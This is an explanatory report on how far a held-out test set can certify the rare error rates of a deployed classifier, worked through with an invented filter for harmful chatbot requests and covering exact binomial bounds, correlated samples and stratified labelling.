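# What a held-out test set can certify about the rare errors of a deployed classifier

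## What a held-out test is asked to prove

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts mail, and a content filter sorts the requests people send to a chatbot. Before release, developers usually run the classifier on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used only to measure the finished classifier. They count the mistakes and infer how often the classifier will err in use. This inference is well understood for common errors. It is harder for rare errors, because a test of ordinary size may contain only a handful of them or none, and what developers can conclude then depends on assumptions they cannot check with the test itself.

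Most two-way classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. In a filter for harmful requests, the score might range from 0 to 1 and rise with the apparent likelihood of harm. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter flags every request that scores 0.8 or more and passes the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. For testing, a classifier with a new threshold counts as a new classifier, because results for the old threshold do not carry over.

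### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. The learning algorithm fits the classifier to the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices along the way, such as which design to keep and where to put the threshold. The test set should be used only once, after every choice is final. Lecture slides from mlfoundations (2021) contrast this ideal workflow with the typical one, in which researchers download data with a fixed split and reuse the same test set repeatedly.

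Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, followed the ideal of leaving the test sets unused until every setting had been chosen. They compared six kinds of classifier on 16 datasets and chose the settings by repeatedly fitting on nine tenths of the training data and scoring on the remaining tenth.

The separation matters because errors on training data are a biased guide to errors on new data. A program that merely stored every training example with its label would make no mistakes on those examples and could be worthless on anything else. The classifier is already fixed before it is run on the test set, so finding its error rate is the ordinary problem of estimating an average, as the textbook chapter *Generalization* explains. Mathematicians can also derive limits on future error from the training data alone, but *Combining Train Set and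 Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) found those limits often too loose to be informative. Held-out examples cannot help to train the classifier, and sometimes a few more training examples would have made it much better.

Statisticians held data back long before machine learning existed. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, cites a 1931 education study in which Larson split a sample at random to see how much less successful a formula was on data not used to make it. Stone preferred to call such a check "assessment" because "validation" had a "ring of excessive confidence". In pattern recognition, the practice developed in work on handwriting. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, collected letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman later offered to mail the data to anyone who asked. Bledsoe trained a recogniser on characters from 40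 of these people and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, consider this the likely first documented training-test split in machine learning.

In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), Highleyman noted that experimenters usually estimated a machine's probability of error as the share of test patterns it got wrong, and he asked how good that estimate was. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), shared test data became the norm in artificial intelligence later, when the US defence research agency DARPA put its money and authority behind the Common Task Framework.

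### A filter for ten million requests

This report uses one invented example throughout. A filter screens 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 20,000 requests, including 900 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 100.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |
| Passed | 100 | 9,979,900 | 9,980,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

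Prevalence is the share of inputs that are truly positive, meaning harmful. Here it is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. That is a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the same figure as an initial estimate of the share of ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The flagging rate of 0.2% is on the high side for a modern system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a filter that refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

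The filter can make two kinds of error. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of unsafe content it fails to flag, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of safe content it wrongly flags, here 19,100 out of 9,999,000, or about 0.19%. Published comparisons often give the complements of these rates. Artificial Analysis, for instance, reports recall (the share of unsafe content caught, here 90%) and specificity (the share of safe content allowed, here about 99.81%).

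Of the 20,000 requests the filter flags, 900 are harmful, which is 4.5%. Of the 9,980,000 it passes, 100 are harmful, which is about 1 in 100,000. The filter wrongly flags fewer than two harmless requests in a thousand, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

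The figure of 1 in 100,000 sounds far better than the 10% miss rate, but both describe the same 100 requests. The figure is low mostly because harmful requests are rare. Even without a filter, only 1 request in 10,000 would be harmful, so the filter reduces that rate by a factor of ten.

The overall error rate, which combines both kinds of mistake, is an even worse summary. The filter makes 19,200 errors a day, a rate of 0.192%. A filter that passed everything would stop nothing, but it would make only 1,000 errors a day, a rate of 0.01%, and so would look 19 times better. Any claim about rare errors has to specify the kind of error and the group of inputs over which the rate is averaged.

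### One classifier, many error rates

An error rate is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution fixes how often each kind of input occurs with each true label. The one that matters in the end is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and true labels that occurs in use. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the error rate on a distribution the true error, and its symbol for true error includes both the classifier and the distribution. Nobody can observe the true error, because nobody knows the distribution in full. A tester observes only the number of errors on a sample.

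Suppose the filter's developers test it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, each group typical of its kind in real traffic. They should expect about 100 misses and 2 false alarms. The overall error rate is 5.1% on this test, against 0.192% in use, and 99.8% of the flags are right, against 4.5% in use. These figures differ only because harmful requests make up a much larger share of the test than of real traffic.

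The miss rate and the false positive rate stay the same under that change, but they still depend on the kinds of harmful and harmless requests the filter receives. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests are plainly worded and the filter catches all of them, while the other 200 are disguised and it catches half. It misses 100, as before, so its miss rate is 10%. With 200 plain requests and 800 disguised ones, the same filter misses 400, and its miss rate is 40%.

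Real differences can be as large. Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. According to Orr and Kang, it recognised 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated it on their own data. Testers sometimes choose an unrepresentative distribution on purpose. OpenAI picks conversations likely to provoke bad responses to find where a model still needs work, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can be excellent for finding faults without measuring how often they will occur.

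Even a tester who wants one number has to decide what it describes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Claims about deployment always concern a wider population, for which the uncertainty is larger because another selection of test questions would have given another score.

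### Estimates, bounds and single cases

In the experiments by Shah and Shanian, four of the six classifiers sorted 4,062 held-out mushrooms into edible and poisonous without a single error. The natural estimate of their error rate is zero, but they may still err on other mushrooms. An upper confidence bound expresses this uncertainty as a number, computed from the sample by a rule whose result falls below the true error rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests. Shah and Shanian set that share at 2.5% and obtained a bound of 0.09%, or roughly 1 error in 1,100 mushrooms. The next section explains how to calculate the bound from the error count.

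The perfect score is compatible with an error rate of zero, but also with one of 0.09%, which would mean 9,000 errors a day at 10 million inputs a day. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) objects that studies still present accuracy as evidence even though an average does not show how uncertain it is, and recommends reporting upper limits on future error.

The confidence level attached to a limit describes the rule used to compute it, not the classifier. If many testers each apply the rule to a fresh sample, at most 2.5% of them will get a limit that is too low. A tester with only one sample cannot tell whether the resulting limit is too low.

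Neither an estimate nor a bound is a guarantee about each single case. In the scenario with disguised requests, the 10% miss rate is an average over plain harmful requests, which never get through, and disguised ones, which get through half the time. Methods that decide case by case whether to rely on a prediction have the same limit. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) defines one measure for the expected risk overall and another for the average risk per accepted case, and both are averages. An average is usually enough for a spam filter, but it is much less reassuring for a high-stakes error, which is serious enough that a single occurrence matters and later correction cannot repair it.

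### The certification argument

A certificate is a statement that, at a given confidence level, the error rate on a given distribution is at most a given limit. For the filter, the statement might be that, at 95% confidence, the miss rate on the requests it will receive in use is at most 12%. Justifying such a statement requires five premises.

1. The test set has enough items for the claim, and they are independent draws. If there are too few, even a perfect score leaves the limit uselessly high, and if many are near-copies of one another, the calculation counts the same evidence several times and sets the limit too low.
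2. The labels are correct. If they are not, the test measures agreement with the labellers, and a harmful request that they marked harmless counts in the filter's favour when it passes.
3. The model did not meet the items in training. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, lets a model reproduce remembered answers, and it will do worse on fresh inputs.
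4. Nobody used the items to choose the classifier or its threshold. If developers test twenty versions and release the best scorer, part of its lead is probably luck, which will not last into deployment.
5. Test inputs come from the deployment distribution. Under distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution tested and the deployment distribution, the limit may hold for the test inputs and fail for the real ones.

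These premises and the error count imply, at the stated confidence, that the deployed classifier's error rate is at most the calculated limit.

The independence of test items is easy to overestimate. Draws are independent when the outcome of one gives no information about the next, as with coin tosses. Langford treats each test item as a toss of a coin whose bias is the true error rate. But his own example is a rain forecast, and he concedes that days are only roughly independent, and only when they are far apart. A thousand requests from one user, or from one template with the names changed, are far from independent. Their effective sample size, the number of independent, unseen items that would give the same information, could be a few dozen.

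Langford calls independent drawing from the distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" in this theory. The distribution generates both inputs and labels, so wrong labels violate the assumption, and so does traffic that changes after the test. Even experts' labels can be doubtful. The clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases. An error rate of a fraction of a percent has no settled meaning on such material, because the experts disagree far more often than that about what counts as an error.

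Keeping the test items from the model and its developers is more a matter of procedure, much of which an outside tester can enforce. Langford describes a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples. NIST (2026) has launched a similar programme that runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sealed environment to reduce the risk of contamination. But secrecy alone does not satisfy premise 4. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) points out that withholding the questions does not justify selecting on the scores. A developer who never sees an item but receives a score for each of twenty versions can still pick the one that scored best by chance. A claim that covers all the versions needs a wider margin, calculated for all of them jointly.

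A false premise does not change the arithmetic, so zero errors on 4,062 items yield the same limit whether the items were fresh or memorised. Errors in use that clearly exceed the limit can show that something went wrong, but as *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* notes of its own bounds, a discrepancy does not identify which assumption failed. The filter's operator may not even notice a discrepancy, because finding the 100 missed requests would mean searching the 9,980,000 that passed.

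## From a count of test errors to a bound on the error rate

In the mushroom experiment, a perfect score on 4,062 items gave an upper limit of 0.09% on the error rate. If the true error rate were 0.2%, the classifier would have a 99.8% chance of classifying each mushroom correctly, and the probability of getting all 4,062 right would be 0.998^4062, or about 0.03%. So a rate of 0.2% is hard to believe after a perfect score, but a rate of 0.05% is still plausible because it would produce a perfect score 13% of the time. The limit is the rate at which a perfect score has a probability of 2.5%, the share of misleading tests that Shah and Shanian were willing to accept.

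### The exact binomial bound

The same reasoning works for any number of errors. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934, and *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) explains it in detail. Let n be the number of test items, k the number of errors among them, p the unknown true error rate, and α the share of repeated tests in which the limit may be too low (5% for 95% confidence).

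1. If the items are independent draws, any particular sequence of results with i errors has probability p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). There are C(n, i) such sequences, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Adding up the cases from i = 0 to i = k gives the probability of k errors or fewer, F(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).
2. As long as k is less than n, F falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1. A worse classifier is less likely to make so few errors.
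3. Reject every value of p for which F(k; n, p) is α or less, since so few errors would be surprising at that rate.
4. Because F falls steadily, the rejected values are all those from some cut-off upwards. The cut-off is the upper confidence bound U, and it solves F(k; n, U) = α.

The limit falls below the true error rate only if the test produces a count that leads the tester to reject that rate. These are the lowest counts, from zero up to some maximum, and by step 3 their combined probability at the true rate is at most α. The limit is therefore too low with probability at most α, for every true rate and sample size. The items can differ in difficulty, because a random draw from a mixture of easy and hard inputs still has one overall chance of error.

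For most counts the equation has no simple solution, but any spreadsheet can compute U as a quantile of the beta distribution. In Excel, the formula for 95% confidence is BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). Scholz gives a check case of 12 errors in 1,600 trials, with an observed rate of 0.75% and a limit of 1.21%. If the filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test requests, the limit on its miss rate is about 11.7%, which supports the certificate of "at most 12%" in the previous section.

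Because errors come in whole numbers, the method's limit is usually too low in fewer than 5% of tests. Statisticians disagree about whether this extra caution is a fault. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, want the actual confidence to be close to the nominal 95%, and they recommend shorter intervals whose actual confidence is sometimes a little lower. Scholz, who is concerned with accidents and defects, prefers the Clopper-Pearson method and regards the extra caution as a bonus. Scholz's choice is right for a certificate, because a certificate promises that the limit will be too low in at most the stated share of tests.

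### Tests without errors

With no errors, F has only one term, and the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n). At 95% confidence and for large n, U is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Each additional test error increases the numerator by less than two.

| Errors observed | Limit at 95% confidence | Items needed for 1% | Items needed for 0.1% | Items needed for one in a million |
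|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | 2,995 | about 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | 4,742 | about 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | 6,294 | about 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | 7,752 | about 7.8 million |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many items, but raising the confidence level takes relatively few more. Iyer's 2015 NIST slides, *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, give the numerators for a test with no errors at other confidence levels: 2.3 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% cuts the risk of a misleading limit by a factor of fifty and requires only 2.3 times as many items.

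Some testers who see no errors in n test items assume that the next item would have been the first error, and report an error rate of 1/(n + 1). Scholz calculates that this figure, used as an upper limit, has only 63% confidence.

Engineers have long used zero-error tests to show that devices are reliable. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. Letting a minor buy a restricted item is a legal matter, while flagging an adult only takes up some of an employee's time. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues therefore require the software to make no errors on minors, then measure how many adults get through without a check. For error-rate limits of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, they test 60, 600 and 1,500 minors, rounding up slightly from the formula.

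Their procedure is an ordinary zero-error test, except that they set the threshold after the test, just above the highest age the software estimated for any minor, so every system passes. They acknowledge that this can make a system look more reliable than it is, which is the general danger of choosing a threshold on the test data.

Their simulated results also show how much can depend on a single item. With 600 minors, one badly overestimated age pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through. With 1,500 minors and no such outlier, the threshold was 25.1 years and 77% got through. Other testers would allow a few errors to avoid this. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues would rather improve the test set until any outlier is clearly a software error, because tolerated errors can hide both bad test items and real failures. That is reasonable when testing is easy, as it is for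 them, but less so when positive examples are hard to find.

### Why the usual shortcuts fail

The interval in most introductory textbooks approximates the spread of test results with a normal distribution, or bell curve. At 95% confidence, it is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n), where n is the number of test items. If the test finds no errors, the observed rate and the margin are both zero, so even a ten-item test would imply that the classifier never errs. Langford objects that no finite test can justify an interval of zero width, and attributes the problem to the normal approximation, which fits the actual distribution poorly when errors are rare.

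The textbook interval can also fail when the classifier makes errors on the test. Brown and colleagues calculated how often the interval contains a true error rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 test items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all tests. Their interval ends at 0.5006% with 591 items, just above the true rate, and at 0.4997% with 592, just below it.

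Textbooks usually advise using the interval only when at least 5 or 10 errors are expected. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this condition without knowing the true error rate. Even with 10 expected errors, the actual confidence can fall to 92.6%, however large the sample.

Hoeffding's bound is valid for every sample size, but it is extremely wide for rare errors. The upper limit is the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/α) / (2n)). For 2,995 items without an error, this gives 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the exact method. Lowering the Hoeffding limit to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million error-free items, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion.

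Langford's derivation shows why Hoeffding's bound is imprecise for rare errors. The probability of a perfect score is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. To get a formula that is easy to solve for any number of errors, the derivation replaces the exponent np with the smaller quantity 2np². At p = 0.001, 2np² is 500 times smaller than np, so the tester needs 500 times as many items to reach the same confidence. The loss is modest for common errors. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 items, the exact interval at 90% confidence runs from 30% to 47%, and Hoeffding's runs from 26% to 50%.

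Hoeffding's bound is still useful for results that are not simply right or wrong, as long as they have a known minimum and maximum. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies control software that has learned by trial and error, applying Clopper-Pearson to the share of runs that fail and Hoeffding to the average reward per run.

### Measuring a rate instead of bounding it

An upper limit on the error rate is enough to show that errors are acceptably rare. Predicting the number of misses next month, or telling which of two good filters is better, requires an estimate of known precision, and that takes more errors in the test set.

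Testers of biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, use a rule of 30. A test must produce at least 30 errors for them to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. With 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, for example, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002) credits the rule to Doddington, and Iyer cites *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues.

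The number 30 follows from how much a count of rare events varies by chance. The standard deviation of such a count is about the square root of its expected value, or 5.5 for an expected 30 errors. About 90% of counts fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the expected value, which here is 9 errors, or 30%. Because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count, an estimate within 10% takes about 270 errors by this arithmetic. Iyer's more careful approximation gives 276, while ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, gives 260.

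To apply the rule, the tester should set the test size by dividing 30 by the expected error rate. That gives 3,000 items for an expected rate of 1%, and 30 million for one in a million, ten times the minimum for a bound at the same level. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to test until the thirtieth error, because the test size would then not be known in advance. Scholz derives a separate bound for tests that stop at a preset number of errors.

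Thirty errors also give a much tighter limit, relative to the observed rate, than one error does. According to ISO/IEC, the limit at 95% confidence after thirty errors is 41/n, about a third above the observed rate of 30/n. After one error, the limit is almost five times the observed rate.

### A perfect score on 100,000 requests

Suppose the filter's developers improve it, then draw 100,000 requests at random from its traffic and have experts label them all. If the new filter makes no errors on these requests, its overall error rate is at most 0.003% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

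But only about 10 of the 100,000 requests are harmful, because prevalence is 1 in 10,000. Only harmful requests can be missed, so n is 10 for the miss rate, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Iyer works out the same case of ten error-free trials and notes that the rule of three, which gives 30%, is a little too high for so small a sample.

At 1,000 harmful requests a day, a miss rate of 26% would let 260 through. This is consistent with the 0.003% limit on the overall error rate, even though that limit is thousands of times lower, because 0.003% of 10 million daily requests is 300 errors. A test with ten harmful requests cannot rule out that nearly all of those errors are misses. Even the original filter, which misses 10% of harmful requests, would catch all ten about 35% of the time.

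The number of harmful requests in such a sample varies by chance. With 5 of them, the limit would be 45%, and with 15 it would be 18%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the developers need 299 harmful requests, which takes a random sample of about 3 million requests. For 0.1%, they would have to label about 30 million requests, which is three days of traffic. They can label fewer requests by sampling likely harmful ones more heavily, provided they correct for the oversampling afterwards.

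### Good classifiers that fail the test

The sample sizes for zero errors in the table are minimums, and a classifier tested on so few items will probably fail unless its error rate is well below the limit. A classifier whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, by design. At half the limit it passes only about 22% of the time, because halving the error rate raises the probability of zero errors from 0.05 to roughly the square root of 0.05. At a tenth of the limit it passes 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the error rate must be about 1/58 of the limit. For a test of 2,995 items and a limit of 0.1%, that is about one error in 58,000 inputs.

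A failed test does not show that the error rate is above the limit. ISO/IEC distinguishes results that support a claimed rate, results that refute it and results that do neither. For a claimed rate of 0.1% tested on 2,995 items, zero errors support the claim, seven or more refute it at the same confidence, and one to six do neither. Repeating the test on fresh items until the classifier passes does not solve this, because a classifier exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

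A better plan is to use a larger test and allow some errors, fixing the test size and the number of allowed errors beforehand. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a planning formula for systems that act on a prediction only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstain, such as a moderation program that blocks some comments and leaves others to humans. The paper examines how likely a given test is to produce a certificate for the error rate among the predictions the system acts on.

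The calculation first uses F, the function from the exact bound, to find the largest number of errors e for which F(e; n, L) ≤ α, where L is the permitted error rate. This is the most errors the classifier can make on the test and still pass. Its chance of passing is then F(e; n, q), where q is its actual error rate. Priye and colleagues compared this formula with simulated tests in 432 settings, and the predicted and simulated pass rates differed on average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

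In their main example, the permitted error rate is 10% and the system's actual rate is 5%. The smallest possible test has 29 items and allows no errors, and the system would pass it about 23% of the time. To give the system an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 179 items and can allow up to 11 errors. If the permitted error rate is 0.1% and the actual rate is 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 19,400 items and up to 12 errors, which is about six and a half times as many items as the smallest zero-error test for that limit.

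The number of test items required grows slowly with the number of certificates. If a developer wants separate certificates for fifty groups of inputs and a total risk of 5% that any of them is wrong, each certificate is allowed a fiftieth of that risk, and the number of items per group rises from 179 to 450. The gap between the actual and permitted error rates matters far more. With fifty groups, raising the actual rate from 5% to 9% shrinks that gap to a fifth of its size and increases the requirement from 450 items per group to 13,407. This is about thirty times as many, because the two rates are now almost the same and therefore harder to tell apart.

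The formula requires the actual error rate, which the test is supposed to measure, so a developer has to guess it from validation data. Priye and colleagues used the formula to decide which groups of inputs to merge before certification. With the true rates, their planner certified 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than a simple rule that balanced the amount of data per group, but the gain fell to half a percentage point when the rates were estimated from limited data. A bad guess can make the test too large or too likely to fail, but it does not make the certificate less trustworthy, because the pass mark depends only on n, L and α.

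### Ten requests from each user

All these calculations assume that the test items are independent. Mansfield and Wayman call the rules of 3 and 30 over-optimistic for biometrics because people differ. Ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000. ISO/IEC mentions "goats", people whom a system fails to recognise much more often than average. A content filter may likewise fail much more often on some users, such as those who write in a dialect it handles badly or who have found a way to disguise their content from it.

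The loss is easy to calculate if every user contributes the same number of requests. Suppose there are u users with m requests each, and score each result 1 if the filter errs and 0 otherwise. A single result has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between two results from the same user. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the filter gets each user's requests either all right or all wrong.

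The variance of one user's error count is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each r × p(1 − p), which add up to m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Users are independent, so the variance of the error rate over the whole test is p(1 − p)/(um) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of requests by it gives the effective sample size.

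If a filter makes no errors on 3,000 requests, ten from each of 300 users, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence depends heavily on r.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0% |

Collecting more requests from the same users soon adds little to the effective sample size, which stays below u/r however large m becomes. For 300 users and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 600.

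When a test contains errors, the tester can see how they cluster. ISO/IEC gives a variance formula that uses the number of errors per user and does not require r. If the 3,000 requests contain 30 errors, the observed error rate is 1%. The formula gives a standard error of 0.17 percentage points if 30 users account for one error each, and 0.58 if three users account for ten each. In the second case, the usual margin of two standard errors would extend below zero. For such cases ISO/IEC suggests the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the error rate each time. The draws must take whole users, with all their requests, to preserve the clustering.

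None of these methods works when the classifier makes no errors on the test set. Every user then has zero errors, so the formula gives a variance of zero and every bootstrap sample has an error rate of zero. ISO/IEC uses the rule of three in this case, but that rule assumes independence, which is in doubt here. The value of r has to come from another source, perhaps an earlier test of a similar filter that did make errors.

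Testers who generate their own items can avoid the problem. GS and colleagues restart their simulator from a new random state before each run, so nothing carries over. With real traffic, the closest equivalent is to take one request per user.

If the data already contain ten requests per user, the tester can still get an upper limit on the error rate without knowing r by treating each user as a single item. A user counts as affected if the filter errs on any of the ten requests. If none of 300 randomly drawn users is affected, the exact upper bound on the share of affected users is 1% at 95% confidence. The error rate per request cannot be higher than that share, because unaffected users contribute no errors. The 1% limit therefore applies to the error rate too, however strongly each user's results are correlated.

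## Dividing the test sample into strata

Because harmful requests are so rare, randomly sampling the filter's traffic is an inefficient way to find misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate recall within a given margin of error is inversely proportional to prevalence.

The developers know some things about each request before anyone labels it, such as its score, language and length. They can use this information to divide the requests into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and decide how many requests to label from each.

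Evaluators may divide a test sample into strata to estimate the overall error rate more precisely from the same number of labels, or to get a separate limit on the error rate in each stratum. These two aims require different allocations of labels. If the strata are languages, one with 0.1% of the traffic hardly affects the overall rate, so a design chosen for overall precision will give it very few labels. A separate limit for that language takes as many labels as one for English.

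### The weighted estimate

Let W_h be the share of traffic in stratum h, n_h the number of labelled items from it, k_h the number of errors among them and p_h its true error rate. The overall error rate is Σ W_h × p_h, and its estimate is Σ W_h × k_h / n_h. Weighting by traffic share corrects for oversampling, so the estimate is right on average however the developers divide the labels among the strata, provided every stratum gets some.

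Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, give the variance of this estimate, which for large strata is Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h. If the classifier were always right or always wrong within each stratum, which never happens in practice, every term would be zero and one label per stratum would be enough. Kumar and Raj formed their strata from the classifier's output, which reduced the variance by more than 65% in several cases. This method works even when privacy rules prevent the tester from seeing the inputs.

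The simplest way to divide n labels is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share of traffic, n_h = W_h × n. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). It gives more labels to larger strata and to strata where the classifier's results vary more.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows why this is the best choice by adding one label at a time. An extra label in stratum h lowers the variance by W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h(n_h + 1)). If each new label goes where the reduction is largest, the allocation is optimal for every total number of labels, and the counts approach Neyman's proportions. The Huntington-Hill method uses the same arithmetic to apportion seats in the US Congress.

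### Finding the filter's misses

The filter passes 9,980,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are misses. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of passed requests contain 80 of the misses, a rate of about 1 in 1,250 requests. The other 99% contain the remaining 20, a rate of about 1 in 494,000.

Under Neyman allocation, the top stratum has a weight of 0.01 × √0.0008, or about 0.00028, and the rest has a weight of 0.99 × √0.000002, or about 0.0014. The top 1% of requests therefore gets about 17% of the labels. The table compares this with other designs for a test of 100,000 labels, drawn over many days like this one.

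| Design | Labels in the top 1% | Misses the test should find | Standard error of the estimate of 100 daily misses | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 1,000 | 1 | 100 | none |
| Proportional allocation | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | under 0.1% |
| Equal allocation | 50,000 | 40 | 64 | 2.4-fold |
| Neyman allocation | 16,700 | 14 | 53 | 3.5-fold |

Equal allocation finds the most misses but gives a less precise estimate than Neyman allocation, because it leaves too few labels for the other 99% of requests. Even with Neyman allocation, 83% of the remaining variance comes from that larger stratum. In about 84% of tests, the 83,300 labels in that stratum will include no misses, and the estimate will be near 80. If they include one, it counts as 119 misses, and the estimate rises to about 200. A reviewer who mistakenly marks one harmless request in that stratum as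 harmful would have the same effect.

Proportional allocation barely reduces the variance here, because it removes only the part that comes from differences between strata, Σ W_h(p_h − p)², where p is the overall error rate. That part is large only if the classifier is often wrong in some strata and rarely wrong in others, but even in the filter's top stratum, fewer than 1 request in 1,000 is a miss.

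*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) recommends that practitioners in computer vision always stratify by predicted accuracy and allocate labels proportionally. In tests of an image classifier on a large collection of tasks, with ten strata, the gain in precision ranged from nothing on one set of images to about tenfold on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The recommendation is safe, since proportional allocation never does worse than plain sampling when the strata are large. But for errors as rare as the filter's misses, nearly all the gain has to come from unequal allocation.

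### Allocating labels without knowing the error rates

Neyman allocation depends on the error rate in each stratum, which is what the developers are trying to find out. They can label a small pilot sample first and use its error rates to allocate the remaining labels. Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot gives poor estimates, while a large one uses up most of the labels before the optimal allocation can begin.

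A small pilot can greatly increase the squared error of the estimate. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a classifier with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%, and compared several designs with an ideal one that used the true variances. Depending on the budget, a two-stage design with a pilot had 4 to 38 times the squared error of the ideal, and a design that updated its estimates after every label had 5 to 79 times. Giving every stratum the same number of labels never led to more than 1.5 times the squared error of the ideal.

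They found the same pattern with a real classifier of online comments, whose error rate fell from 31% in the least confident fifth of its predictions to 2% in the most confident fifth. Of 2,000 labels, the ideal design gave 703 to the least confident fifth. The design that kept updating gave that fifth 1,506 labels and had 34 times the squared error of the ideal design.

The cause is clearest in a stratum with few errors, where a pilot may find none. The estimated variance is then zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further labels. For the filter, a pilot of 1,000 requests from the lower 99% would have only a 0.2% chance of finding a miss. Developers who trusted such a pilot would spend the rest of their budget on the top 1% and never learn about the other 20 misses.

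Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by drawing a plausible variance for each stratum at random. The range they draw from narrows as labels come in, so a stratum with few labels still has a chance of getting more. In the simulation with five error rates, this kept the squared error within about 15% of the ideal. They also advise setting a minimum number of labels per stratum, because a design meant to estimate a single average can neglect small groups that matter for safety.

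Neyman allocation can also fail when it uses the classifier's confidence scores instead of a pilot. Fogliato and colleagues found that it sometimes did worse than plain random sampling. On one set of photographs, it assigned too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, although the results on those images varied considerably. Adjusting the scores to match observed accuracy fixed the problem when the scores came from a second, better model, but this adjustment also requires labelled data.

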